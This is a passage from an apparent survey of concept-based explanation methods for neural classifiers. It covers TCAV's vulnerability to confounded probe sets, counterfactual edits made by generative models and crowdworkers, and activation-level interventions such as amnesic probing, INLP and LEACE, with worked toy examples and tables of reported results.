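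TCAV also did well in a larger test by Yang and Kim (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They trained ten networks to recognise ten kinds of scene. They pasted dogs into every picture of a bamboo forest and no other scene for the first network, into two kinds of scene for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog is a useful clue to a bamboo forest only if few other scenes contain dogs.

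Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six networks, and by at most 2 points for the other four. Of the methods that Yang and Kim compared, TCAV followed this drop most closely. But because the drop is nearly a step, a method could do well just by separating the two groups of networks. Yang and Kim also subtracted the score of the network trained with dogs everywhere. This would cancel the error of a method that gave every ignored dog 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the method would not be penalized.

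### Correlation in the training data and in the probe set

In the caption experiment without noise, the caption matched the object in every training picture, a stronger correlation than the one between colour and orientation in the 99/1 bars. If TCAV only measured which concepts occur with a class, the caption "cab" and the image of a cab should have had similar scores.

A likely explanation is that Kim and colleagues broke the correlation when they made the CAVs. For the caption examples, they kept the word and shuffled all the other pixels, so no cab appeared next to it. Yang and Kim did something similar with 100 pictures of dogs pasted into various scenes and 100 scenes with no pasted object. Goyal and colleagues don't describe their probe sets. If they took red and green bars from their lopsided training set, the CAV would have tilted towards orientation, as it did in the earlier calculation.

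Correlation in the training data can teach a network to use colour, and then a high score for colour is correct. Correlation in the probe set changes only the vector that the analyst calls "red". The toy layer shows how this affects the sensitivity. One network ignores colour and has the gradient (1, 0), while another uses both properties and has the gradient (0.7, 0.3).

| Network | Sensitivity with a balanced probe set | Sensitivity with a 90/10 probe set |
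|---|---|---|
| Ignores colour | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Uses colour somewhat | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The balanced probe set clearly separates the two networks. With the unbalanced probe set, their sensitivities are almost the same and both TCAV scores are 1.

This explanation fits the experiments, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole difference. Kim and colleagues compared two concepts in the same network, and Yang and Kim compared networks with each other. Both comparisons are easier than judging a single score against 0.5. Training might also merge two concepts inside a network, in which case even balanced pictures would give a tilted CAV. The red triangle results did not settle whether this happens.

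### Why the significance test does not help

The significance test is good at rejecting a concept whose score varies by chance from run to run. It can miss a confounded concept, whose score doesn't vary much because every run draws its pictures from a pool with the same correlation.

Suppose an analyst tests the network that ignores colour on the 60/40 bars. In each run, the analyst draws 50 red and 50 green bars and subtracts the average green activation from the average red one to get the CAV. About 30 of the red bars and 20 of the green bars will be horizontal. The CAV tilts towards "horizontal" whenever the red sample contains more horizontal bars than the green one. This happens in about 97 percent of runs, and each of those runs gives a TCAV score of 1. Over 500 runs, the average score is about 0.97, more than 60 standard errors above 0.5.

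Drawing 200 bars of each colour makes the problem worse, since nearly every run then gives a score of 1. Significance means that another draw from the same pool would probably give a similar result. It doesn't show whether the pool links colour to orientation. To remove the confounding, the analyst has to change which pictures are in the pool rather than add runs.

An ignored concept can pass the test even without confounding. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) repeated the bars experiment with colour independent of orientation. Their network classified every test image correctly. Its sensitivities to colour were small compared with those to orientation, but they were mostly positive in two layers and negative in the third. Colour still counted as significant in two of the three layers.

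This probably happens because a trained network seldom ignores a concept completely. Small leftover weights give small slopes, which TCAV counts as fully as large ones, so the score can be extreme if the slopes have the same sign for most images. In Schrouff and colleagues' tests, the scores of irrelevant concepts were typically close to 0 or 1 and flipped between the two when the CAV was retrained on a new sample. The 0.76 that Goyal and colleagues report could be an average of such scores, with about three runs in four near 1 and the rest near 0.

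Schrouff and colleagues proposed a score that depends on the size of the sensitivity, and it stayed near zero for the irrelevant concepts. They also applied both scores to a network that recognises basketball. TCAV gave 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race, but the new scores for both were indistinguishable from those for vectors trained on shuffled labels. The true effects of gender and race are unknown, so this result doesn't show that the network is unbiased. Including size also doesn't remove confounding, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy layer, the false sensitivity to "red" is 0.62, which is not small.

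### Controlled tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments confirm that TCAV can give high scores to concepts a network ignores. They also suggest that correlation is only one cause, and that TCAV can miss concepts a network uses.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary CAVs with deliberately misaligned ones, which are trained on examples without the concept to detect features that merely accompany it. It concludes that a linear classifier often reaches high accuracy while relying heavily on such features. This supports the tilted-CAV explanation, but the paper doesn't measure how the tilt affects a TCAV score.

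Rane and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment with their skin-cancer classifier, because they varied only the test pictures. No training picture contained the microscope lens, yet TCAV gave it a high score in all nine test sets, with both filters and patterns. These scores went up and down as the link between lens and melanoma grew stronger, but if correlation were the whole cause, they should have risen, as the linear classifier's scores did.

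Rane and colleagues repeated the test with a timestamp. The network had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp, so they took the timestamp's true importance to be zero. With patterns, it received about 9 percent of the total importance of 18 concepts and classes, where an equal share would be under 6 percent. With filters, its share ranged from 0.5 to 11 percent across test sets. They didn't paste in a timestamp to check that the melanoma logit stayed the same, so part of each score could reflect a real response to something unfamiliar.

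Rane and colleagues' simulation has a firmer ground truth. They generated images from a causal graph with 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the image, much as a patient's income doesn't appear in a brain scan. An analyst can still compute a CAV for such a concept if its labels correlate with something visible. They compared their own method with seven others, including TCAV with both kinds of CAV. For each of the seven, 65 to 79 percent of the error in the two layers before the logit came from wrong estimates for the confounders and from attributing effects to concepts that only correlated with a visible one. However, the reference was each concept's effect on the layer's activations, not on the logit, and TCAV scores are on a different scale, which accounts for some of the error.

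Other researchers have used correlations as the ground truth. *E-TCAV* (2026) tests a faster version of TCAV on photographs of celebrities. Because 99.35 percent of the blond people in the photographs wear no necktie, it treats a low score for "necktie" in the class "blond" as correct. A method that only reported correlations in the photographs would pass this check. If the network ignores neckties, the right score is about 0.5, and only an intervention could show whether the network ignores them.

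In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that a control classifier can have the same flaw. They trained networks to detect a single clinical concept, so that they would know which concept a correct explanation should identify. One network was trained to separate the quarter of skin images with the highest scores for a blue-white veil from the quarter with the lowest. But veils are rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images had a score of at least 0.5, so the two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in visible blood vessels.

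TCAV ranked "veil" first in six of eight settings, which was enough to pass. Rahman and colleagues call this circular because they had chosen the concept pictures using the same veil scores, which also selected for blood vessels. In generated images, raising the blood-vessel setting moved the network's logit by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil setting. This comparison is rough because the veil setting was not very reliable, but the difference between the groups already shows that the network had an easier cue than the veil.

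They then built better controls by pairing images that differed strongly in one concept and hardly at all in the other six. Of 16 networks trained on such pairs, TCAV identified the target concept in 11. It failed for all four vision transformers and one other network. Captum's version, with its default settings, failed for all three networks they tested it on. In these failures, TCAV did not rank the target concept first, so they are not overestimates. Some may not be errors, because a network can learn to predict a concept's label from something that accompanies the concept.

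Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, from which it could learn nothing useful about melanoma. On real test images, its logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the properly trained melanoma classifiers. Yet its largest TCAV effect, measured as the distance from the average score of random CAVs, was 83 percent of the typical largest effect for those classifiers. In the last layers of two of the three architectures, every run had to give exactly 0 or 1, which exaggerates such effects, but the figure was still 65 percent in the middle layers. The slopes in the shuffled-label network may well be real, but TCAV counts only their signs, so they looked almost as important as those in a network that can recognise melanoma.

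## Changing the concept in the input

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses a concept is to change the concept in the input and see whether the output changes. The changed version is a counterfactual input if it is otherwise identical to the original. This test needs no CAV, layer or gradient, so it works on any classifier one can run. It also replaces the first three premises of the argument for grounding with the single assumption that the edit changes only the concept.

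### Redrawing and pasting

This assumption is safest when researchers generate the inputs with their own program. Goyal and colleagues could redraw each bar in the other colour, and each digit in any of 13 colours, without moving or reshaping it. Comparing the predictions within each pair can also reveal effects that cancel out in the average, as they did for the earlier classifier, which depended on colour but had a CaCE of 0.

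Pasting an object into a photograph changes only the pixels that the object covers. Goyal and colleagues started from scenes without the object, which is easier than removing one and filling in the background behind it. But a pasted object may have a sharp outline or the wrong lighting, and a classifier could respond to those. Pasting an irrelevant object of the same size in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from the pasting. If a dog changed the output by 0.30 and a vase by 0.25, little of the effect would be specific to dogs.

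Many concepts cannot be pasted into an image. Goyal and colleagues give the example of testing whether a person's sex affects the output of a classifier that recognises doctors. The ideal edit would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They suggest approximating such edits with a generative model, a network that produces new images.

### Edits by a generative model

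They chose a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. In this version, both networks also receive the image's class and concept labels. Since the concept label already gives the bar's colour, z only has to describe the rest, such as the bar's position and width. Changing the concept label and decoding again should then produce the same bar in the other colour.

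Goyal and colleagues estimate CaCE from the VAE in two ways:

Decoder only: f(decode(z, C = 1)) − f(decode(z, C = 0)), averaged over random values of z

Encoder and decoder: f(x) − f(decode(z of x, C = 0)), averaged over real images x that have the concept, with the labels and the sign reversed for images without it

The class label stays the same. The version with the encoder can also estimate the effect for a single photograph, such as one the classifier got wrong.

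| Images | Share of each class with the concept | True CaCE | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Red bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Red bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

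Estimates made with the decoder alone were within about 0.06 of the true effect in every test on bars and scenes. With the encoder, the estimate was often about half the true effect, and for the 99/50 bars it was a tenth. For the coloured digits, both estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect.

Goyal and colleagues don't explain why the encoder made the estimates worse. Both versions use the same decoder, so the error must come either from the encoder's inferred z or from comparing a real image with a generated one. That comparison is a problem in either case, because reconstruction alone can change the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives a real photograph 0.90, the VAE's reconstruction of it 0.75, and the reconstruction without the concept 0.70. The estimated effect is 0.20, but 0.15 of that comes from the reconstruction. Comparing the two generated images would give 0.05.

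The decoder's good results also come from a fairly easy test. In all three datasets with a known truth, the researchers had correlated the concept only with the class, and the VAE received the class as a separate label. But in the doctor example, the confounder might be a white coat that nobody has labeled.

They also tested photographs of celebrities, using a classifier that sorts faces into men and women and the concept "blond hair". The true effect was unknown, so they compared the VAE with StarGAN, a network that edits faces to match a list of attributes. When 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men in the training photographs were blond, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.52. The decoder alone gave 0.59. The encoder and decoder together, which had done badly on bars, gave 0.51, closer to StarGAN's value. However, StarGAN's value also came from comparing real photographs with edited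 ones, so the two methods could share an error.

One classifier was trained on photographs in which 95 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men wore glasses. It assigned a probability of 0.88 that a person wearing glasses in one photograph was a woman. When the VAE removed the glasses, that probability fell to 0.40.

Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests for the VAE. The positive test treats the class label itself as the concept, since turning a 3 into a 7 should have nearly the largest possible effect. For the coloured digits, the effect was 0.152, against a limit of about 0.2. The null test adds a dummy concept that appears on each image with probability one half. The dummy concept's effect should be zero, and the estimate was 0.003. Goyal and colleagues point out that failing a test suggests the estimate is badly wrong, but passing doesn't show that it is right.

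The null test is especially weak at detecting confounding, because the dummy concept is independent of everything else. A harder test would use a VAE trained on the 99/1 bars and a classifier confirmed, by repainting bars, to ignore colour. Any effect of colour measured with the VAE would then be the VAE's error.

### What an edit has to get right

A generative model can learn the same confounding as the classifier. Suppose men in the training photographs wear white coats more often than women, and the doctor classifier gives 0.9 to anyone in a coat and 0.3 to anyone else, regardless of sex. A generative model trained on these photographs may remove the coat when it turns a man into a woman. If it does so for half the men in coats, the estimated average effect of sex for this group is 0.3, although the true effect is 0.

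Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, discuss this risk for their own method, which uses StarGAN to explain classifiers of age and attractiveness. If two concepts are correlated in the data and only one is on the analyst's list, the editor may change both in an edit labelled as changing only the listed one. This could hide the kind of shortcut the analyst is looking for. Listing both concepts helps, because StarGAN's training then penalises it for confusing them. Bjøru and colleagues checked the edits by eye, which would reveal a missing coat but not a faint change in texture.

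The edit must also change the concept alone, which isn't always possible. Making a green bar red also removes the green, so the effect of "red" depends on the colour it replaces. A classifier could respond strongly to a change from green to red and not at all to a change from orange to red. Goyal and colleagues therefore define CaCE for a pair of values when a concept has more than two.

Some concepts also cause others. Age causes grey hair, for example, so an editor that makes a face older could also turn the hair grey. Leaving the hair alone measures the direct effect of age on the prediction, and letting it change measures the total effect. The direct effect depends on which other concepts are held fixed. If every visible sign of age were held fixed, changing the age would not change the image, and the direct effect would be zero.

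Bjøru and colleagues calculated both effects of make-up for young women without make-up whom the classifier had rated unattractive. Adding make-up alone changed the rating for 35 percent of them. When make-up could also alter how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows looked, the figure was 41 percent. The second figure depends on a causal graph of facial features that the researchers built with help from a language model. The graph includes an arrow from gender to smiling, which they concede may not represent a true causal process.

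The edited input must also still resemble real data. After StarGAN gave grey hair to people the age classifier had rated "young", the classifier rated 58 percent of the men and 18 percent of the women "old". But the images with grey hair looked worse than the other edited images, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the changes. StarGAN also has only two age categories, "young" and "old", so it may make a person near the boundary look younger while editing another attribute. Running each photograph through StarGAN without changing any attribute would show how many ratings change because of the editor alone.

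These problems make it hard to tell which method is wrong when edits and TCAV disagree. Among men with arched eyebrows whom the classifier rated unattractive, a small step away from the "arched eyebrows" CAV raised the logit for "attractive" in only about 1 percent of cases. But when StarGAN removed the arched eyebrows from the young men in this group, the classifier rated 21 percent of them attractive. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that correlated concepts influenced the CAV. StarGAN may also have made the men look younger. Or the logit may fall at first and rise later, in which case both results could be correct.

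Finally, the effect depends on how the inputs are produced. One could replace a male doctor in a photograph with a woman in the same clothes and position, or with a woman who looks as female doctors typically do in such photographs, perhaps with different clothes and longer hair. The first edit better tests whether the classifier responds to sex itself, while the second better predicts how it will treat the photographs of women it receives in use. A classifier that relies on clothing could keep its prediction after the first edit but change it after the second.

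### Reviews rewritten by people

Text is easier to edit than photographs. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to change what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. Each edit was meant to make one of these concepts positive, negative or unmentioned and leave everything else the same. For example, "excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster" in a review that still praises the decor and complains about the waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text for all four concepts and gave it one to five stars. In 99 percent of cases, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

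The pairs show how both a classifier and readers respond to each concept. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the readers' rating by 1.84. For service, the prediction rose by 1.42 stars but the readers' rating by only 0.98, so the classifier may give service too much weight.

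Some edits do not isolate the concept they were meant to change. A crowdworker asked to make the ambiance negative in one review wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The edit meant to leave the ambiance unmentioned was "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first got one star and the second got five, but the difference has little to do with ambiance. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and the ratings in most of these pairs differed by at most one star. A one-star difference is as large as some of the effects the benchmark measures, though it is small for most purposes.

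CEBaB is mainly used to test explanation methods. For each pair of texts, a method has to predict the individual effect of the concept without seeing the edited text. This effect is the classifier's output for the edited text minus its output for the original. Each output is a list of five probabilities, one per star rating, so the effect is also a list of five numbers. One measure of error compares only the directions of the predicted and actual effects. It is 0 if they match, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

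| Method | Error in direction for BERT |
|---|---|
| Another review with the desired labels | 0.61 |
| Regression on the four concept labels | 0.63 |
| ConExp | 0.72 |
| TCAV | 1.00 |
| Random guess | 1.00 |

The method in the first row was meant as a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food, it finds another review with bad food and the same labels for the other three concepts, and uses the classifier's output for that review. The baseline was better than most of the specialised methods at estimating both the direction and the size of the effects, though a method that deletes concepts from the activations was slightly better on direction, at 0.59.

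TCAV did no better than guessing, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the baseline and the regression, unlike TCAV, receive the direction of the change. If TCAV's slopes are similar for good and bad reviews, they will be right for changes in one direction and equally wrong for changes in the other, and the errors will average about 1. Abraham and colleagues also used the slopes rather than the TCAV score, so the result is weak evidence about how well the score works for a whole class.

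### Learning to predict the effect of an edit

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses some of the edited reviews to train a second network, called a causal proxy model, to copy the classifier. Given an original review, the proxy has to produce the same output as the classifier. When the same review comes with a marker that means, for example, "food becomes negative", the proxy has to produce the classifier's output for the edited review. After training, it can estimate the effect of an edit without anyone having to write the edited review. Another version of the proxy represents the change by swapping some of its activations instead of adding a marker.

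Edited reviews are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with a different real review that had the desired labels. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual effects for BERT, which depends on both their direction and size. The best earlier result was 0.74.

| Method | With sampled reviews | With human edits |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on concept labels | 0.74 | 0.73 |
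| Edits written by GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Proxy with a marker | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Proxy with swapped activations | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The regression hardly improved with the additional data, so the gains probably come from learning directly how the output changes when a concept changes. But the same group of crowdworkers wrote both the training edits and the test edits, so a method could improve by learning how they rewrite reviews, for example that they often delete a sentence to remove any mention of the food. The proxies still beat the earlier methods with the sampled reviews, which contain no such habits, although by less.

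A proxy is also a separate model, so its predictions about the classifier can be wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by replacing the classifier with the proxy. The BERT proxies trained on sampled reviews scored 0.70 and 0.67 at predicting stars, compared with 0.70 for the original classifier, and both kinds of proxy were better at predicting their own responses to edits than those of the original classifier. This only helps people who can replace the classifier they want to explain.

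### Edits written by language models

GPT-3 needed examples of human edits to reach 0.45. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, instead used a causal graph to write the language model's instructions. The model has to change one concept and keep its confounders fixed, but it may change mediators, which are concepts that the first one affects. On CEBaB, this gave strong explanations of five classifiers. Searching existing texts for a close match was up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit, and it beat the earlier matching methods. Averaging over several edits or matches improved every method they tested.

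Gat and colleagues also introduced a criterion called order-faithfulness. An explanation method meets it if, whenever the method ranks one concept's effect above another's, the true effect is also larger. The estimated sizes don't have to be accurate. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this criterion if the classifier's average output for the approximate texts equals its average output under the true intervention. They don't prove that texts edited by a language model satisfy this condition.

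Tests of language-model edits can also be circular. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark, about people's positions on topics such as abortion, and had GPT-4 write the reference edits. The results were similar to those on CEBaB, but using one language model's edits as the reference may inflate the scores of edits written by another.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human edits by generating texts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o turns the concept values into a text of about 300 words, using a template for the structure and a persona with details such as hobbies. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again, keeping the noise, template and persona the same. They set GPT-4o to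 always choose the most likely next word, so that chance doesn't add other differences.

The three datasets are job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. The error in the table combines three distance measures. The order score is the share of comparisons a method gets right, and guessing would score about 0.5.

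| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Match by a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by general similarity of the text | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edit by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The matching methods all beat the language-model edits, which reverses the result on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB rewards imitating how people edit a short review, which language models do well. In LIBERTy, the reference is the text that the equations and GPT-4o would have produced. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change their degree. The editor could change such mediators but had to infer how. A matching method has less to infer because it takes its texts from the same process as the reference.

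This doesn't show that the edits were bad in general, because someone who wants to know whether a classifier responds to gender itself would prefer an edit that leaves the degree alone. The LIBERTy reference also includes any habits of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o writes more confidently when the applicant is a man, that tone counts as part of the effect of gender. Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" rather than gold because the texts and the process behind them are synthetic.

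They also tested how well ConceptSHAP, which builds on TCAV, ranks concepts for a whole model. In each of the two cases they list, its top three included only one of the three concepts with the largest true effects. For a model predicting violence against nurses, the largest true effects came from gender, department and age, but ConceptSHAP's top three were gender, race and seniority.

The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were not trained on these datasets, were mostly less sensitive to race, gender and age than the three models that were. Toker and colleagues attribute this to measures against bias in later training. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o also responded less than the trained models to headaches and general weakness, which are not demographic, and it was the most sensitive of the five to race in the interviews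 with nurses.

### Adjusting for confounders instead of editing

Matching does well, but it doesn't make editing unnecessary. It adjusts for confounders, much like comparing red and green bars within each orientation, and it works only if the analyst has recorded every confounder. CEBaB and LIBERTy nearly meet this condition because their designers chose the concepts and labelled them in every text, though the matching methods often had to predict the labels.

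Photographs rarely come with such a list. Suppose the doctor classifier ignores sex but adds 0.3 for a stethoscope, and among people in white coats, 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women have one. An analyst who has recorded the coats but not the stethoscopes will find a difference of 0.12 between men and women in coats, even though sex has no effect.

Each additional confounder multiplies the number of combinations that the photographs need to cover. Twenty concepts that are each present or absent have 1,048,576 combinations, and most collections will have no photographs for many of them. A regression can fill the gaps, but only by assuming how the concepts' effects combine. The analyst also has to leave out mediators, because holding them fixed would remove part of the total effect.

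Adjusting for the image itself does not replace the list, even though the image contains everything the classifier sees. Goyal and colleagues point out that the concepts cause the pixels. Two images with identical pixels show the same person, so there is no difference in sex to compare.

Gat and colleagues prove a more general limit for methods that use only observed data. They take any process that generates texts, add a hidden confounder, and choose a classifier for which this change reverses which of two concepts has the larger effect. The observed data look the same before and after the change, so the method ranks the concepts the same way in both cases and is wrong in one.

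## Changing the concept inside the network

If an analyst can't edit the stripes in a photograph without disturbing the rest of it, they can change the network's activations instead. They run the photograph through the first part of the network, alter the activations at one layer, and let the later layers compute the logit as usual. The new logit shows exactly what the later layers compute from the altered activations, but it is harder to show that the alteration corresponds to a change in the stripes.

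### Nudges, shifts, removals and swaps

Below, *a* is the activations of one input, *b* is the activations of another, and *v* is a direction of length 1, such as a CAV. There are four common ways to intervene.

| Intervention | New activations |
|---|---|
| Nudge | a + εv, with ε close to zero |
| Shift | a + αv, with α as large as the analyst likes |
| Removal | a − (a · v)v |
| Swap | b instead of a, or a + ((b − a) · v)v to swap only along v |

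The dot product a · v is the amount of v in the activations a. Removal, also called projection, sets this amount to zero, and a swap along v replaces it with the amount from another input.

TCAV measures how the output responds to a very small change in a concept, so it can miss the effect of a larger change. Suppose a unit's input s measures the strength of the stripes and its output is max(0, s − 1). At s = 0.5, the output and slope are both 0, but raising s to 2 raises the output to 1. A unit's output can also level off, as in min(s, 1). At s = 2 the slope is 0, but removing the stripes (s = 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0. Levelling off is the more likely problem for zebras, because photographs of them already contain strong stripes.

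A shift can detect both effects, but the analyst has to choose its size. A sensible choice is the typical difference in v between pictures with and without the concept, because a much larger shift can produce activations that no input would produce. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, saw signs of this when they added concept directions to the activations of language models. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the increase in probability went to the 2.5 percent of words that were already most likely. Other words gained substantial probability only with stronger shifts, which also made the text less fluent.

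### Removing a misnamed direction

Removing a concept gives misleading results if its direction is wrong, even though removal seems the most natural way to test what a classifier would do without the concept. The earlier bar classifier uses only orientation, and its "horizontal" logit equals the first of two activations. The lopsided examples gave (0.62, 0.78) as the direction for "red". A red horizontal bar has activations (1, 1), so its component along that direction is about 1.41. Subtracting this component leaves (0.12, −0.10), and the logit falls from 1 to 0.12. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the classifier depends heavily on colour. Removing the correct direction, (0, 1), would leave the logit at 1.

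| Bar | Logit before removal | Logit after removing (0.62, 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| Red horizontal | 1 | 0.12 |
| Green horizontal | 1 | 0.61 |
| Red vertical | 0 | −0.49 |
| Green vertical | 0 | 0 |

Before the removal, the classifier ignored colour and gave bars with the same orientation the same logit. Removing "colour" made its output depend on colour, and the red bar's logit is now 0.49 lower than the green bar's in each orientation.

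### Amnesic probing and its controls

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the internal representations of the language model BERT to study which ones it needs to predict words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for a property, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new linear classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

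Any large change to the activations can harm a network, so two controls help test whether the damage comes from removing the property. One removes the same number of directions, chosen at random, instead of those that encode the property. The other gives the model the correct labels for the property and retrains its last step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

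BERT originally predicted about 94 percent of words correctly in this test, in which it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
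| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear classifier could identify the start of a phrase from BERT's internal representations with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Removing the broad part of speech harmed them much more than random removal did. Restoring the part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97 percent, above the original 94, partly because the retraining helps even an undamaged model. When BERT could not see the word it was predicting, removing part of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. After the removal, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another.

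The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. This version of BERT has only 768 activations per word, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 74 percent.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests, comparing INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes the difference between each group's average activation and that of the rest. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), introduced in *LEACE* (2023), also equalises the averages but is designed to change the activations as little as possible. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, with the result of random removal in brackets.

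| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal lowered accuracy more than real removal did for two of the three properties. The newer methods passed the random control every time, and restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97 percent. But the estimated effects were far smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original study. The ranking of the properties also changed, and the detailed part of speech now mattered most.

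Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested concept removal on classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value in all their training examples. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept removed was sentence length. Repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated in the examples used for the removal.

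Stopping early did not avoid the problem. When the two labels matched in 80 percent of examples, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points. The removal had made the classifier more dependent on length, just as it had made the bar classifier dependent on colour. Kumar and colleagues also tried to remove information about negation words from a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences. This classifier had not learned to use those words either, and it ended up guessing whenever the removal examples contained any correlation between negation and contradiction.

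They prove that such mixing can occur even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly. A linear classifier trained to maximize its margin can increase it by also using features that accompany the concept in the examples nearest the boundary. They conclude that amnesic probing will give false alarms, but they describe it as measuring only a drop in accuracy and omit its comparison with random removal.

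The bar classifier shows that the controls don't always prevent a false positive. In a layer with hundreds of activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to orientation, so removing it would hardly affect the logit. If the analyst then restores the colour labels, the last step can learn to add 0.49 to the logit of every red bar. Horizontal bars then get 0.61 and vertical bars 0, which is enough to classify them all correctly. Removing "red" therefore passes both controls, even though the classifier never used colour. Elazar and colleagues warned that a linear classifier can rely on features that merely correlate with a property, and they urged caution about causal conclusions.

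Kumar and colleagues recommend a more direct check, which is to apply the same removal to a classifier known to ignore the concept. For the bars, one could keep the layer fixed and train a new last step on green bars only. If removing "red" changes that classifier's logits, the removal has taken out more than colour.

### What later erasure methods guarantee

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the examples with and without the concept have the same average activations. The method makes these averages equal using the linear map and fixed shift that give the smallest average squared change in the activations. The guarantee is exact only for the examples used to compute the edit.

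For the 200 lopsided bars, LEACE gives logits of 0.6 for red horizontal bars, 1.4 for green horizontal, −0.4 for red vertical and 0.4 for green vertical. The red and green bars both average 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. But within each orientation, a red bar's logit is 0.8 lower than a green bar's, so the edited classifier depends on colour more than it did after the simple projection.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some distortion of this kind is unavoidable. If a concept is associated with the class, any edit that hides the concept from linear classifiers both in the whole set and within each class also destroys the linear signal for the class. In the bars example, a logit that measures only orientation is higher on average for red bars, because most of them are horizontal. An edit can make the red and green averages equal without discarding orientation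 only if it treats red and green bars with the same orientation differently.

One proposed version of LEACE removes only the differences within each class between examples with and without the concept. For the bars, it correctly leaves the "horizontal" logit unchanged. In a test on chest X-rays, the class was a collapsed lung and the concept was a chest tube. About 88 percent of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers had become worse at the diagnosis. The proposed version recovered most of that loss.

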